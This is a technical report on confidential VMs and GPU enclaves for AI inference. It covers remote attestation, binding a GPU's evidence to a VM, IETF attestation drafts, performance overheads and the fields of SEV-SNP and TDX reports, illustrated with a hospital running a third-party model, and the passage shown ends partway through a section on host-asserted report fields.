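# Confidential VMs and accelerator enclaves for AI workloads: attestation, keys, phase state and outbound traffic

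## What do confidential VMs and attestation do?

Confidential computing is a set of techniques for running software on somebody else's computer without letting the owner read or alter the data. Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and on a network, but a program has to decrypt data before it can compute on them. On a rented server, anyone who controls the system software can then copy the decrypted data out of memory. Two mechanisms close most of that gap. A trusted execution environment (TEE) uses hardware isolation designed to prevent the host's operator and system software from accessing the memory of the program running inside it. Remote attestation lets a distant party check what hardware and software make up that environment before sending it any secrets.

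The Confidential Computing Consortium, the field's industry body, defines confidential computing in *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) as the protection of data in use by computation in a "hardware-based, attested" TEE. Under the Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026), a customer who moves a workload into a protected virtual machine (VM) but never checks its attestation isolates the workload from the host's administrators without meeting that definition. Without the check, nothing prevents sensitive data from being released to a machine that has been misconfigured or downgraded.

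AI inference, the running of a trained model, needs two owners' secrets to be unencrypted at the same time. These are the user's inputs and the model's weights, the numbers produced by training. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design guide by the security company Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, rules out computing directly on encrypted data because that technique is not yet practical at the scale of today's models. The practical problem is therefore who can access the data while it is unencrypted.

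### What a TEE keeps from whom

The Confidential Computing Consortium requires a trusted execution environment (TEE) to prevent outsiders from viewing or changing the data in use inside it and from changing its code. Outsiders may include other programs on the machine, the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that divides one physical computer into several virtual ones), the administrators and the owner of the hardware.

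The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) from ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, describes how confidential computing protects main memory. The processor reads encrypted data from memory and decrypts it with a key that belongs to the running workload. The workload computes on unencrypted data inside the processor, which encrypts the results before writing them back to memory. The key is stored in hardware, and no software can read it, whatever its privileges. A hypervisor that reads the VM's private memory gets ciphertext.

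The host still has considerable control over a confidential VM. In *Confidential Computing in Linux for x86 virtualization*, Reshetova and Bilbao describe a host that creates and destroys the VM, limits its processor time and network bandwidth, and usually loads its firmware, kernel and start-up parameters. They treat the firmware, kernel and parameters as untrusted until attestation shows them to be genuine. The host also controls the VM's access to most devices, so it can supply malformed input, a false time of day or poor randomness. Kernel developers could once assume that hardware was trustworthy, but now they have to check data from a virtual disk or clock.

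A TEE does not hide the program by default. ANSSI points out that the host copies the start-up image into memory in clear text, so an attacker on the host could read any password or key that a developer had left in it. Secrets therefore have to arrive after the environment has started, and the sender needs a way to find out what will receive them.

### Process enclaves, confidential VMs and accelerator enclaves

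The forms of TEE differ mainly in where they draw the protection boundary. A process enclave, best known from Intel's SGX, protects part of one application. The developer splits the program into a trusted part inside the enclave and an untrusted part that talks to the operating system. The trusted part can be small enough to review properly. But splitting an existing program is laborious, and ANSSI observes that many users instead put whole applications into enclaves with third-party compatibility code, losing the advantage of a small trusted part. Process enclaves also performed badly on memory-intensive workloads and did not support GPUs, which most large models run on.

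A confidential VM is a whole virtual machine run as a TEE. AMD's SEV-SNP, Intel's TDX and Arm's CCA are the main technologies. Existing software runs in it without changes to the source code, and the hardware gives each VM its own temporary encryption key. The drawback is a larger trusted computing base, which is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for the security claim to hold. In a confidential VM, this includes a complete operating system with its drivers and services. Some of the trusted computing base may also come from the cloud provider, the party that the customer wanted to exclude. Cloud providers typically supply the VM's early boot firmware, and ANSSI found in October 2025 that no cloud offering for confidential VMs let a customer audit the full chain of boot code.

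A CPU's memory protection does not extend to a GPU, which is a separate device with its own memory. An accelerator enclave is a TEE that covers the GPU or other AI chip, its memory and its link to the CPU. NVIDIA's H100 offers one. Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026) warn in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, a survey of six TEE platforms, that a boundary around one component does not automatically cover the rest of a system. A boundary that protects the model's computation may leave out storage services, external tools and the path between CPU and GPU.

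### A hospital, a model and the parties around them

Suppose a hospital wants a language model to summarise patient records. As the tenant, it rents a confidential VM with one GPU from an infrastructure operator and runs another company's model in it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that in such cases the data owner, the model owner and the service provider each regard the other two as attackers. The hardware vendors are a fourth party, since everyone else depends on their chips.

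| Party | What it has at stake | What it fears |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital (tenant) | Patient records and the model's answers | The operator's staff read them in memory; the model provider's code copies them out |
| Model provider | Weights and architecture of the model | The operator or the hospital copies the model |
| Infrastructure operator | Its machines and its customers' confidence | A tenant attacks the host or a neighbour; customers suspect it of reading their data |
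| Hardware vendor | The signing keys in its chips | Someone with access to a machine extracts a key and forges evidence |

These interests conflict over the program that runs inside the VM. It handles both the records and the weights unencrypted, so whoever builds it could add a way to leak either one. If the model provider builds it, the hospital has only the provider's word that the records stay inside. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose letting all parties audit the source code and making the build reproducible, so that each party can compile the same source and check that it gets the same file. They list the hospital's ability to audit as optional. Without it, the system may still keep the records confidential, but the hospital has to trust the model provider as well as the operator.

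The hardware vendor differs from the other parties because they cannot check it from outside. ANSSI counts the manufacturer as a possible attacker, along with anyone in its supply chain who could copy the private keys held in the chips. It notes that the security claims of confidential computing exclude such attacks.

The workload in the hospital's VM passes through four phases. At boot, the host loads the image and the hardware records what it loaded; the VM holds no secrets yet. In provisioning, the VM attests, obtains the key to the encrypted weights and loads the model onto the GPU. In serving, it takes in patient records and returns summaries. Once retired, it should have no usable key and no way to get one. Otherwise, an attacker could restart an old, flawed version and have it request keys. Pattern Labs and Anthropic advise operators to withdraw a decommissioned enclave's access to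 decryption, especially if it was retired because of a security flaw. The protected record of the current phase and of the permissions the workload has already used up has no standard name, so this report calls it "phase state".

### One attestation, step by step

Attestation rests on four pieces of cryptography.

- A hash is a short fingerprint of a file: any change to the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly construct a second file with the same one.
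- A signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can compute for a message and that anyone with the matching public key can check.
- A certificate chain is a series of signed statements that leads from a vendor's published root key, link by link, down to the key inside one particular chip.
- A nonce is an unpredictable number for a single use, which the checking party sends so that nobody can pass off an old answer as a new one.

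The usual names for the participants come from RFC 9334, published by the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops many internet standards. The RFC Editor announced it in *RFC 9334 on Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (2023). The RFC itself, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, defines roles and messages but does not specify protocols. The attester produces evidence, a signed statement of measurements and settings. The verifier appraises the evidence and issues an attestation result, which the relying party uses to make a decision. An endorser, usually the manufacturer, vouches for the attester's ability to produce trustworthy evidence. A reference value provider supplies the approved measurements with which the verifier compares the evidence.

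In the hospital's case, the confidential VM with its GPU is the attester. A key broker, which releases keys to workloads whose attestation satisfies its policy, is a relying party on behalf of the model provider. The hospital is also a relying party, because it wants to verify the VM and GPU before it sends a patient's record.

Attestation begins with measurement. As the host loads the image, the trusted hardware computes a hash of the initial memory contents and keeps it for later reports. The host can add memory pages afterwards, but, as ANSSI explains, the hardware does not measure those, so the measured code has to check whatever it loads next. Usually, the firmware measures the boot loader before starting it, the boot loader does the same for the kernel, and the kernel can do the same for the application. If one of them skips this step, the evidence does not cover anything later in the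 chain.

The verifier sends a nonce to the VM, which passes it to the trusted hardware. The hardware puts the nonce in a report with the measurements, processor model and firmware version, then signs the report with a key protected in the chip. The report can also include a public key newly generated by the VM. Only the holder of the matching private key can decrypt a secret encrypted with that public key, and the signed report ties that holder to the measured environment. Without such a tie, an attacker could get a valid report from one machine and present it on behalf of another.

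The verifier follows the certificate chain from the chip's key up to the vendor's root, confirms that the nonce is the one it sent, and compares the measurements with its reference values. It should also reject firmware with known vulnerabilities and any environment running in debug mode, where an attacker could watch the computation. It then produces an attestation result, which may be a yes or no or a fuller description.

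The relying party makes the final decision. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish trustworthiness, a quality of the other system, from trust, a choice that somebody makes about it. For the same reason, they separate the policy the verifier uses to appraise evidence from the policy the relying party uses to act on the result. For example, a company might want to admit only the laptops it owns to its network, not every healthy laptop from a given manufacturer. The hospital faces the same problem, because any customer of the operator could start the same published image on the same genuine hardware, and the evidence would pass. The key broker therefore needs more than passing evidence before it treats a VM as the hospital's.

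The result can reach the relying party in two ways. In the RFC's passport model, the VM gets the result from the verifier and presents it wherever it is needed. In the background-check model, the VM sends its evidence to the relying party, which forwards it to a verifier. The relying party has to trust the verifier in both models. MITRE's *Annex C Threat Model* (2026), a public review draft from the American research organisation, lists as an adversary a verification service, run by the cloud provider or a hardware vendor, that approves evidence it should have rejected. If a hospital relies on the operator's verification service to check the operator's machines, it has to trust the operator again.

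An attestation result can also become outdated, because the VM's state may change right after the hardware signs the report. The nonce only limits how old the report can be. The Confidential Computing Consortium adds that measurements mainly describe the state at launch, and that attestation will not detect a successful exploit after that. Attestation can still be used to reject a version once somebody has found the flaw in it.

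### What is running, which keys it may hold, and what it may send out

Attestation shows what is running, within those limits. The key broker's policy determines which keys the workload may hold, using the attestation result as one input. A key lets the workload decrypt the weights, sign messages or authenticate itself to another service, which can be called cryptographic authority. Neither the measurement nor the key determines what the workload may send out (its egress).

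The hospital's VM can boot from the approved image, get the right key, and still leak a patient's record. If a flaw in the document-parsing code lets a crafted file take control, the program can post the record to an address on the open internet. The launch measurements would still match, the key broker would have followed its policy, and the memory encryption would have worked throughout. The TEE keeps outsiders from reaching in, but it does not restrict what the program inside can send.

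MITRE lists outbound filtering as a separate run-time control that blocks connections to destinations outside an approved list. It cautions that the filter cannot stop data from leaving through permitted channels unless something inspects the contents. The Confidential Computing Consortium is less careful. It says its strictest grade of deployment gives cryptographic assurance that no data can leave a joint analysis between competitors, though it acknowledges on the same page that attestation cannot detect an exploit after launch. Both statements can be true only if the measured code has no exploitable flaw and no outbound path beyond those its reviewers approved. A hash of the code cannot establish either condition.

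### What the usual threat model leaves out

A threat model states which attackers and attacks a design claims to withstand. Those for confidential computing agree that denial of service is out of scope. The operator can switch the hospital's VM off, starve it of processor time or drop its network packets, and no software inside the VM can prevent that.

They also agree that confidential computing addresses threats from outside the workload, and that a vulnerable program remains vulnerable inside a TEE. MITRE singles out attacks that change only data, such as flipping the field that marks a user as an administrator. These attacks run no new code, so even a monitor that watches for unexpected behaviour does not detect them.

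The documents differ on side channels, which are leaks through some by-product of a computation, such as its duration or power consumption. The Confidential Computing Consortium gives a textbook example from elliptic-curve cryptography. A simple routine works through a secret number bit by bit, performing one operation for each 0 and two for each 1, so anyone who can measure the processor's power use closely enough can work out the secret. Adding a dummy operation for each 0 removes that signal. Other leaks are harder to prevent, and according to ANSSI the vendors do not claim to have mitigated attacks that involve observing which memory pages a VM accesses or reading the processor's performance counters. Reshetova and Bilbao nevertheless include side channels in the attack surface of a confidential VM. MITRE expects relying parties to insist on patches for known leaks and accepts unknown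 leaks as a residual risk of sharing a chip with unknown parties.

For the hospital, the most consequential disagreement is over physical attacks. In 2022 the Confidential Computing Consortium placed basic physical attacks in scope, including extracting chilled memory chips and monitoring the memory bus, and excluded only laborious attacks that need long or invasive access to the hardware. The vendors exclude much more. Intel holds that attacks through a device on the memory bus are outside the scope of its memory encryption, and Intel (2025) kept that position after researchers extended such an attack to newer machines. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* announces no mitigation for an attack that requires access to the motherboard, for the same reason. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cite a RAND report that requires TEEs with protection against physical attack for the models most worth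 stealing, which is hard to reconcile with the vendors' stated scope.

MITRE leaves physical security to the cloud provider, but lists a malicious insider at that provider as the first adversary. The hospital would therefore depend on the operator's physical security to stop the operator's own staff. That may be reasonable if the hospital is worried about malware in the hypervisor or a curious administrator who has only software access. If it fears a deliberate attack by the operator itself, ANSSI advises against relying on confidential computing and recommends either a provider the customer trusts or dedicated hardware in a building the customer controls.

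## How is the accelerator tied to the confidential VM?

A large model does most of its computing on the GPU, so patient records must leave the VM's protected memory and cross PCIe, the bus that connects a processor to its devices. The host chooses which device to attach to the VM, and it can read or alter any unprotected data on the bus. Red Hat, whose container platform supports confidential GPUs, lists four conditions for bringing a GPU inside the VM's trust boundary: the GPU must support confidential computing, it must be running in that mode, its link to the VM must be secure, and the VM must attest it before use.

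NVIDIA's GPUs cannot meet these conditions alone. Intel (2026) warns in the documentation for Trust Authority, its verification service, that a GPU is not a complete TEE, because it depends on the CPU's TEE to establish trust in the GPU and to manage the data going in and out.

### From power-on to an encrypted session

The untrusted host must first put the GPU into confidential mode. In the test system in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), the host does this by setting a single bit in one of the GPU's control registers, and the GPU then boots into a confidential state. The host can leave the bit unset and give the VM an ordinary GPU, so the VM needs proof from the GPU itself that the mode is on.

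A root of trust and a private signing key inside the chip make such a proof possible. The root of trust checks the GPU's firmware before the operating system can communicate with the device, so the machine's owner cannot quietly install a modified version. NVIDIA fuses the signing key into the silicon during manufacturing and states that it is never exposed to any software, firmware or host system.

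The host then hands the whole GPU over to the VM, and the NVIDIA driver inside the VM takes control of it. The driver opens a session using the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry protocol that lets a device prove its identity, report its firmware measurements and agree on encryption keys. From then on, the driver and the GPU encrypt their traffic with AES-GCM, which also detects tampering, using keys that only the two TEEs have.

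The GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, so the driver encrypts each piece of data and places it in a bounce buffer, an area of memory outside the VM's protection. The GPU fetches the data from there and decrypts it. Results come back the same way. Asad and Grunseid traced the driver and found that it moves data in pieces of about 517 KB. The commands that tell the GPU what to compute are also encrypted.

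The GPU driver is part of the trusted computing base. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* describes an official NVIDIA driver as the root of trust for attesting the GPU, because the driver sets up the SPDM session. Google Cloud therefore recommends Secure Boot, which lets the VM load only signed drivers. A tampered driver could accept any device or copy the patient records into unprotected memory, even if the GPU's own evidence looked good.

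### Checking the GPU against NVIDIA's values

To attest the GPU, software in the VM passes a 32-byte nonce to the driver. The GPU signs its measurements together with the nonce and returns them with a certificate chain. A verifier, usually the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), checks the signature, the nonce and the certificates, including whether NVIDIA has revoked any of them. It then compares the measurements with reference values that NVIDIA publishes in signed files called Reference Integrity Manifests. There is one manifest for the driver and one for the VBIOS, the firmware that starts the GPU.

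Intel's documentation includes a sample result for two GPUs from Blackwell, the generation after the H100's Hopper. For each GPU, the result lists the chip model and the driver and VBIOS versions, and shows that debugging is off, secure boot is on and the measurements matched. A separate true-or-false value gives the overall outcome for the GPUs in the request.

In composite attestation, Intel's service verifies the VM's evidence itself and forwards the GPU's evidence to NVIDIA's service, NRAS. It then checks the certificate on NRAS's response and embeds that response in its own result. Red Hat's key broker works similarly, and its default policy releases a secret only if both the CPU and GPU appraisals are positive.

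Under this arrangement, NVIDIA makes the GPU, publishes its reference values and judges its evidence. Red Hat's default GPU policy does not require the customer to supply reference values. That is convenient for the hospital, which cannot work out what a GPU's firmware should hash to, but it also means nobody independent of NVIDIA checks the GPU. Intel offers a local verifier, though it still gets the manifests and certificate status from NVIDIA. The local verifier mainly protects against outages. Without it, Intel's service issues no result when NRAS is unavailable, and the nonce can expire during a long delay.

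Genuine GPUs can fail attestation too. Google Cloud lists a known fault in which the measurement at index 9 does not match, and says that stopping and restarting the VM works around it but rebooting from inside the VM does not. A hospital that rejects every mismatch will sometimes reject a sound GPU. If it sets its verifier to ignore index 9, it will also miss real problems there.

### Two valid reports, possibly two machines

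Separate, valid evidence for the hospital's VM and for an H100 does not prove to the key broker that this H100 serves this VM. The operator may have thousands of genuine H100s, and any of them could have produced the GPU's report while the VM was sending records to an unprotected card.

Putting both reports into one result doesn't tie the GPU to the VM. Intel calls its result composite because it relies on several verifiers and contains claims about more than one TEE or device. That definition also covers a VM and a GPU on different servers, which Intel's architecture allows. NVIDIA describes NRAS as checking a bundle that combines the GPU's report with the CPU's measurements. In the procedures that Intel and Red Hat document, however, NRAS appraises only the GPU's part, so it cannot determine which VM the GPU belongs to.

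If both reports contain the same nonce, the verifier knows that both respond to its current request. This doesn't prove that the GPU is attached to the VM, because the host can pass the nonce to any GPU. For example, the two GPUs in Intel's sample return the same nonce, but that alone would not show that they were in the same server.

The VM can also bind the GPU's report to its own evidence. Intel's TDX lets a VM add 64 bytes of its own data to the evidence that the CPU signs, which is enough for a hash of a longer document. If the measured software in the VM collects the GPU's report and includes its hash, nobody can substitute another GPU's report afterwards. In Red Hat's sample result, the GPU evidence appears among the run-time data attached to the CPU's evidence, which fits this approach. *An EAT Profile for Composite Platform Attestation* (Sun, Krishnamurthy and Golizadeh Mojarad,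 2026) proposes a more general form, in which a lead attester, such as the platform's root of trust, signs its own measurements together with hashes of the evidence it has collected from other devices. The proposal, written by Microsoft and NVIDIA staff, dates from September and is still a first draft.

Even a hash of the GPU's report does not show where the VM got the report. The host could attach a fake device that forwards the VM's requests to a genuine GPU elsewhere and returns that GPU's responses.

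The session key addresses this trick if the GPU authenticates the key exchange with a key from the same certificate chain as its report. The fake device cannot complete the exchange because it lacks the genuine GPU's private key. If it also forwards the exchange, the VM and the genuine GPU share a key that the fake device doesn't know, so it can only relay data it cannot read. The remote verifier does not observe this session and has to infer that it exists from the VM's measurements. If those measurements cover the GPU driver, they show that the VM is running one that requires such a session.

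Trusted device assignment moves some of this work from the driver into the platform. Under the relevant PCIe standard, the TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), a device locks its configuration and reports it to the VM. Once the VM accepts the device, the CPU lets the device access the VM's private memory directly, and hardware at both ends encrypts traffic on the bus. The host can no longer change the assignment unnoticed, and the VM no longer needs the bounce buffer. NVIDIA's white paper on Hopper and Blackwell covers both bounce buffers and direct access through TDISP.

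### The two IETF drafts

Engineers at Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA have drafted a common format for the result of attesting a TDX VM with NVIDIA GPUs on Azure. Their draft, *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), specifies separate appraisals for the TDX platform, the guest VM and each GPU, along with a temporary public key for delivering secrets. The engineers intend a relying party to release secrets only if every component is trusted and bound to the others.

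The format has a field called "ear_all_submods_bound" that records whether all the components are provably bound to each other. Its value is "true", "false" or "unknown". This is an improvement on a result that only lists two successful appraisals. But the field is optional, and its definition doesn't specify what proof a verifier needs before it writes "true", so two verifiers could apply different tests and produce the same value.

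Another field records the purpose of the GPU's appraisal. A GPU can attest to the VM that is using it and, through a separate channel, to the operator's management systems. The purpose field lets the key broker reject evidence from the management channel, which may be genuine and recent but contains no information about the hospital's VM. The field also records how the GPU is attached, with one value for bounce buffers and another for TDISP.

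The draft's sample result gives a good reason to check more than the overall verdict. That verdict is "affirming", the format's term for a positive appraisal, even though the sample describes the TDX platform as out of date and lists two Intel security advisories. The GPU's verdict is also "affirming", even though its fuses and some of its firmware are listed as having no reference value. The values are illustrative, but a key broker that checked only the verdict would release the hospital's key to a machine with known vulnerabilities.

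Kostal and colleagues make two assumptions that limit which systems the format covers. They assume that nobody adds a GPU to a running VM, because the result describes the system only as it was when the evidence was collected. They also assume that GPUs don't share confidential data over direct links such as NVLink, NVIDIA's fast connection between GPUs. The hospital's single GPU is unaffected. A model spread across eight GPUs normally has to exchange data over those links, so the format's trust model doesn't cover it, even though the result can include several GPUs.

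The second draft, *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier, Birkholz and Fossati, 2026), standardises the evidence for such an appraisal. It defines a common format for proving the identity of a GPU, network adapter or other device and the state of its firmware and configuration. An earlier version, *EAT DA* (Poirier and Fossati, 2026), already included a field for the TDISP interface report and fields for older PCIe devices. With the interface report in the evidence, a remote verifier could examine the assignment directly rather than infer it from the driver's measurement.

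| Draft | What it standardises | Status |
|---|---|---|
| TDX with confidential GPUs (draft-kykdxy-rats-tdx-cgpu-ear-profile) | The verifier's result | Individual draft; version 02 of 19 July 2026 expires on 20 January 2027 |
| Device assignment (draft-poirier-rats-eat-da) | The device's evidence | Adopted by the IETF's remote attestation working group; continued as draft-ietf-rats-eat-da |

No working group backed the May version of Kostal and colleagues' draft, and the July version is still named as an individual draft. The device-assignment draft is further along. In *Call for adoption*, Smith (2026) asked the working group to decide by 11 September 2026 whether to adopt it, and by 25 September the group had done so, which means it has agreed to work on the text. Neither draft is an IETF standard, and both may still change.

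### Graphcore's design without a trusted CPU

NVIDIA's approach has a binding problem because the accelerator relies on a second TEE. An earlier design from Microsoft and the chip company Graphcore did not need a second TEE. *Confidential Computing within an AI Accelerator* (Vaswani, Volos and colleagues, 2023) describes ITX, a set of experimental extensions added to Graphcore's GC200 chip, which went to manufacturing in 2020.

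ITX has its root of trust on the accelerator board, in a separate chip called the Confidential Compute Unit. This chip creates and shuts down the TEE, signs the attestation report and exchanges keys with the data owners. The report covers the accelerator and the task loaded on it, so a data owner can verify the task and send its key directly to the accelerator. The host only transports ciphertext and can be any CPU, with or without a TEE.

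The GC200's architecture made this easier than it would be on a GPU. Its compiler decides in advance how the chip will use its cores, memory and communication channels, so the compiled program defines all the data movement. Measuring that program gives a fairly complete description of what will run. On a GPU, the driver and other software on the CPU direct the work as it proceeds, so that software has to be trusted. The GC200 also has about 900 MB of memory on the chip, so data moving between it and the cores never leaves the package and needs no encryption.

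Vaswani and colleagues tested ITX on a development board with standard neural-network training tasks and measured less than 5% overhead compared with the same chip without protection. Training with ITX was up to 17 times faster than training on CPUs protected by AMD's SEV-SNP. The extensions took up less than 1% of the chip.

The prototype did not encrypt the links between accelerator chips, and its root of trust communicated with the accelerator over a board-level connection that an attacker could tamper with. Both weaknesses would matter against an operator with physical access. Vaswani and colleagues attribute them to the constraints of the prototype and propose that a later generation put the root of trust on the accelerator chip and encrypt the links. They also say a product would need significant further work.

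With ITX, the hospital would not need to establish which VM the accelerator serves. But the ITX evaluation covered training, where data owners can encrypt their data sets in advance. A summarisation service also has to receive requests, parse documents and return answers, and if ordinary CPU software does this work, it sees the patient records. The hospital would have to do the work on its own computers or use a CPU TEE after all, and Vaswani and colleagues left software for combining ITX with a CPU TEE to future work.

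### One GPU or eight?

Sources disagree about whether a confidential workload can use several GPUs. Ansari's April 2026 survey of hardware mechanisms for enforcing AI rules, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, states that current GPU confidential computing does not support multi-GPU workloads, but NVIDIA documents support for up to eight GPUs.

NVIDIA's account is correct for a single server. Ansari's claim comes from an earlier paper that discussed the H100 and mentioned NVIDIA's plan to add multi-GPU support in its next generation. That generation is Blackwell, and NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* lists the B200 for both single-GPU and multi-GPU use. NVIDIA also supports encrypted NVLink traffic on its eight-GPU B200 and B300 servers. Outside NVIDIA, Asad and Grunseid ran models across eight B200s in confidential mode. In the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace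 NVLink encryption?*, a customer who had found NVLink missing from an eight-GPU confidential VM later confirmed working B200 systems.

The H100 and H200 support several GPUs in one confidential VM only in a mode called Protected PCIe. According to NVIDIA, this mode encrypts traffic between the VM and the GPUs but not the NVLink traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA's announcement of the mode's general availability describes eight GPUs and four switches inside one VM's protection, with attestation that also covers the switches. The release notes refer to tools dated April 2025, so Ansari's statement was already too broad when it appeared. But someone who could tap the links between the GPUs would see model data unencrypted, so for a tenant worried about physical attacks, Protected PCIe is not equivalent to Blackwell's encryption.

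Ansari's broader conclusion still holds despite the correction, because the paper is about verifying the largest training runs. Those runs use hundreds or thousands of chips, far more than the eight GPUs supported in one server. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between servers, which they consider structurally harder to handle under confidential computing.

Software products may impose tighter limits than the hardware. In May 2026, Red Hat's platform allowed one confidential GPU per pod, the unit in which it deploys containers. For its confidential containers, NVIDIA requires all the GPUs on a host to be in confidential mode and assigned to the same VM. Read literally, this requirement would prevent the hospital from renting one GPU in an eight-GPU server while other tenants used the rest. The vendor Super Protocol (2026) advertises Blackwell configurations with one, two, four or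 eight GPUs, so the restriction may come from NVIDIA's container software rather than the chips.

### What the protection costs

NVIDIA ran its own tests of a B300 server running Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, in a TDX VM with confidential mode on and off. The tests used between 4 and 256 simultaneous requests. Confidential mode reduced throughput per GPU by 2.0% to 7.5% when requests and answers were each 1,024 tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and by 1.0% to 3.6% when requests were 8,192 tokens long. NVIDIA's summary, that performance is nearly identical at "up to 98%", reflects the smaller losses in these results.

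Asad and Grunseid work at Confidential.ai, so they are independent of NVIDIA but presumably have a commercial interest in confidential AI. They used a server with two Intel Xeon 6767P processors and eight B200s. In each comparison, they kept the same disks, model files and GPUs, and changed only the GPU's confidential mode and the VM's TDX protection. They restarted the machine between runs because an early test without restarts had shown a 16% loss on a workload whose true loss was 2%.

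| Measured by | GPUs | Workload | Loss in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 1,024 tokens in and out | 2.0–7.5% |
| NVIDIA | B300 server | Qwen3.5-397B, 8,192 tokens in, 1,024 out | 1.0–3.6% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Text generation, tuned software | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Text generation, software as shipped | About 35–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly generation | About 1.5% |
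| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7, mostly generation | About 3% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | Training | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid attribute the 35–39% loss to copying each new token from the GPU back to the CPU. Serving software normally overlaps this copying with other work, but confidential mode makes the scheduler wait for it at every step. Patches to the software can reduce that wait. The encrypted command channel adds a second delay, because the CPU can send the GPU well over a hundred small tasks to generate one token. Sending one task took 3.45 microseconds normally and 15.7 in confidential mode, while the calculations on the GPU ran at nearly the same speed in both. In a synthetic test with about 181 tasks per step, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long when the CPU sent the tasks one by one, but only 1.04 times as long when the software recorded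 them in advance as a CUDA graph, which the CPU can start with a single command.

NVIDIA also used a patched serving framework in its tests and recommends similar changes, so the low figures from both sources apply to tuned systems. A hospital that switches on confidential mode in an older installation without tuning it could lose a third of its capacity.

Using several GPUs adds a second overhead, because the GPUs have to encrypt the data they send each other. The slowdown is greatest while the model is processing a prompt, when the GPUs exchange a lot of data and have to wait for it. During generation, slow memory access hides most of the delay. Summarising patient records involves long inputs and short outputs, so the overhead would be relatively high on eight GPUs. The hospital's single GPU has no traffic between GPUs to encrypt. NVIDIA lists time to first token, which would reflect slow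 prompt processing, among the metrics it collected, but its results table covers only throughput and time per output token.

Start-up also takes longer. Asad and Grunseid measured encrypted transfers to a GPU at about 10 GB per second, so loading 100 GB of weights takes about ten seconds. Using more CPU threads did not help, because about one CPU core does the encryption for each GPU. Their benchmark did not include attestation or the start-up of the confidential VM. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time step that adds no delay to individual requests, which is true only if nobody requests attestation again while the system is running.

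## How do the model, workload, tenant and policy enter the evidence?

The evidence described so far identifies a processor, a GPU and their firmware. The hospital cannot use it to work out which model is on the GPU, whose VM this is or which rules the workload follows. Those facts have to go into the CPU's evidence, which has only a few fixed-size fields. A 64-byte field is too small for a 100 GB model but can hold its hash. What the hospital can conclude from that hash depends on who puts it into which field and whether anybody checks it.

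### The fields of an SEV-SNP report and a TDX quote

SEV-SNP's signed evidence is a 1,184-byte report, and TDX's is called a quote. The SEV-SNP entries below follow AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025), and a Go library documented on pkg.go.dev uses the same sizes. For TDX, *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) gives the sizes of the launch measurement, run-time registers and report data. Linux kernel documentation covers the three fields that the host supplies.

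| Field | Size | Who sets it, and when |
|---|---|---|
| SEV-SNP: MEASUREMENT | 48 bytes | AMD's firmware computes it while the host loads the VM |
| SEV-SNP: POLICY | 8 bytes | The VM's owner chooses it before launch; it covers debugging, migration and similar settings |
| SEV-SNP: HOST_DATA | 32 bytes | The host, at launch |
| SEV-SNP: FAMILY_ID and IMAGE_ID | 16 bytes each | The VM's owner, in an optional signed block at launch |
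| SEV-SNP: ID_KEY_DIGEST | 48 bytes | AMD's firmware hashes the public key that signed that block |
| SEV-SNP: REPORT_DATA | 64 bytes | Software in the VM, with each request for a report |
| TDX: MRTD | 48 bytes | Intel's TDX module computes it while the host builds the VM |
| TDX: RTMR0 to RTMR3 | 48 bytes each | Software in the VM, during and after boot |
| TDX: MRCONFIGID, MROWNER, MROWNERCONFIG | 48 bytes each | The host, before it creates the first virtual processor |
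| TDX: REPORTDATA | 64 bytes | Software in the VM, with each request for a quote |

SEV-SNP's launch measurement is a chain of hashes. For every 4 KB page that the host adds to the VM, the firmware computes:

new digest = SHA-384(old digest, SHA-384 of the page's contents, length of this record, page type, access permissions, page address)

The final value therefore depends on the contents, position and order of the pages. For some page types, however, AMD's firmware enters a zero in place of the hash of the contents, so the digest shows that a page exists but not what it contains. These types include pages that the host explicitly marks as unmeasured and the page in which the host describes the processor's features to the VM. The firmware checks the processor-features page for insecure values, but only within the standard ranges.

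TDX's four run-time registers work in a similar way after launch. Software in the VM can only extend a register, which replaces the old value with a hash of the old value and the new entry, so later code cannot erase an earlier record. According to Tsyrulnikov, container platforms and language runtimes commonly extend RTMR2, while the workload itself extends RTMR3. The SEV-SNP report has no such registers, so whatever starts after launch must enter the evidence through REPORT_DATA or run under the control of code that the firmware has measured.

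The verifier's nonce, the VM's public key and the hash of the GPU's evidence may all need to fit in those 64 bytes of report data. For TDX, Tsyrulnikov hashes seven inputs together with SHA-512, whose output is exactly 64 bytes. The inputs include a nonce, two public keys and an optional hash of further platform evidence. The VM sends the inputs alongside the quote, and the verifier recomputes the hash. The host can also request an SEV-SNP report about a VM, but the firmware then fills REPORT_DATA with zeros and marks the request as coming from the host. A verifier that checks for its nonce will reject such a report.

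### Measured by hardware or asserted by somebody

The fields in an SEV-SNP report are not equally trustworthy, even though the chip's signature covers all of them. The firmware computes MEASUREMENT from the memory contents, but it copies HOST_DATA from the host without interpreting it. The operator could enter the hospital's name in HOST_DATA for any VM on the machine, and the chip would sign the report.

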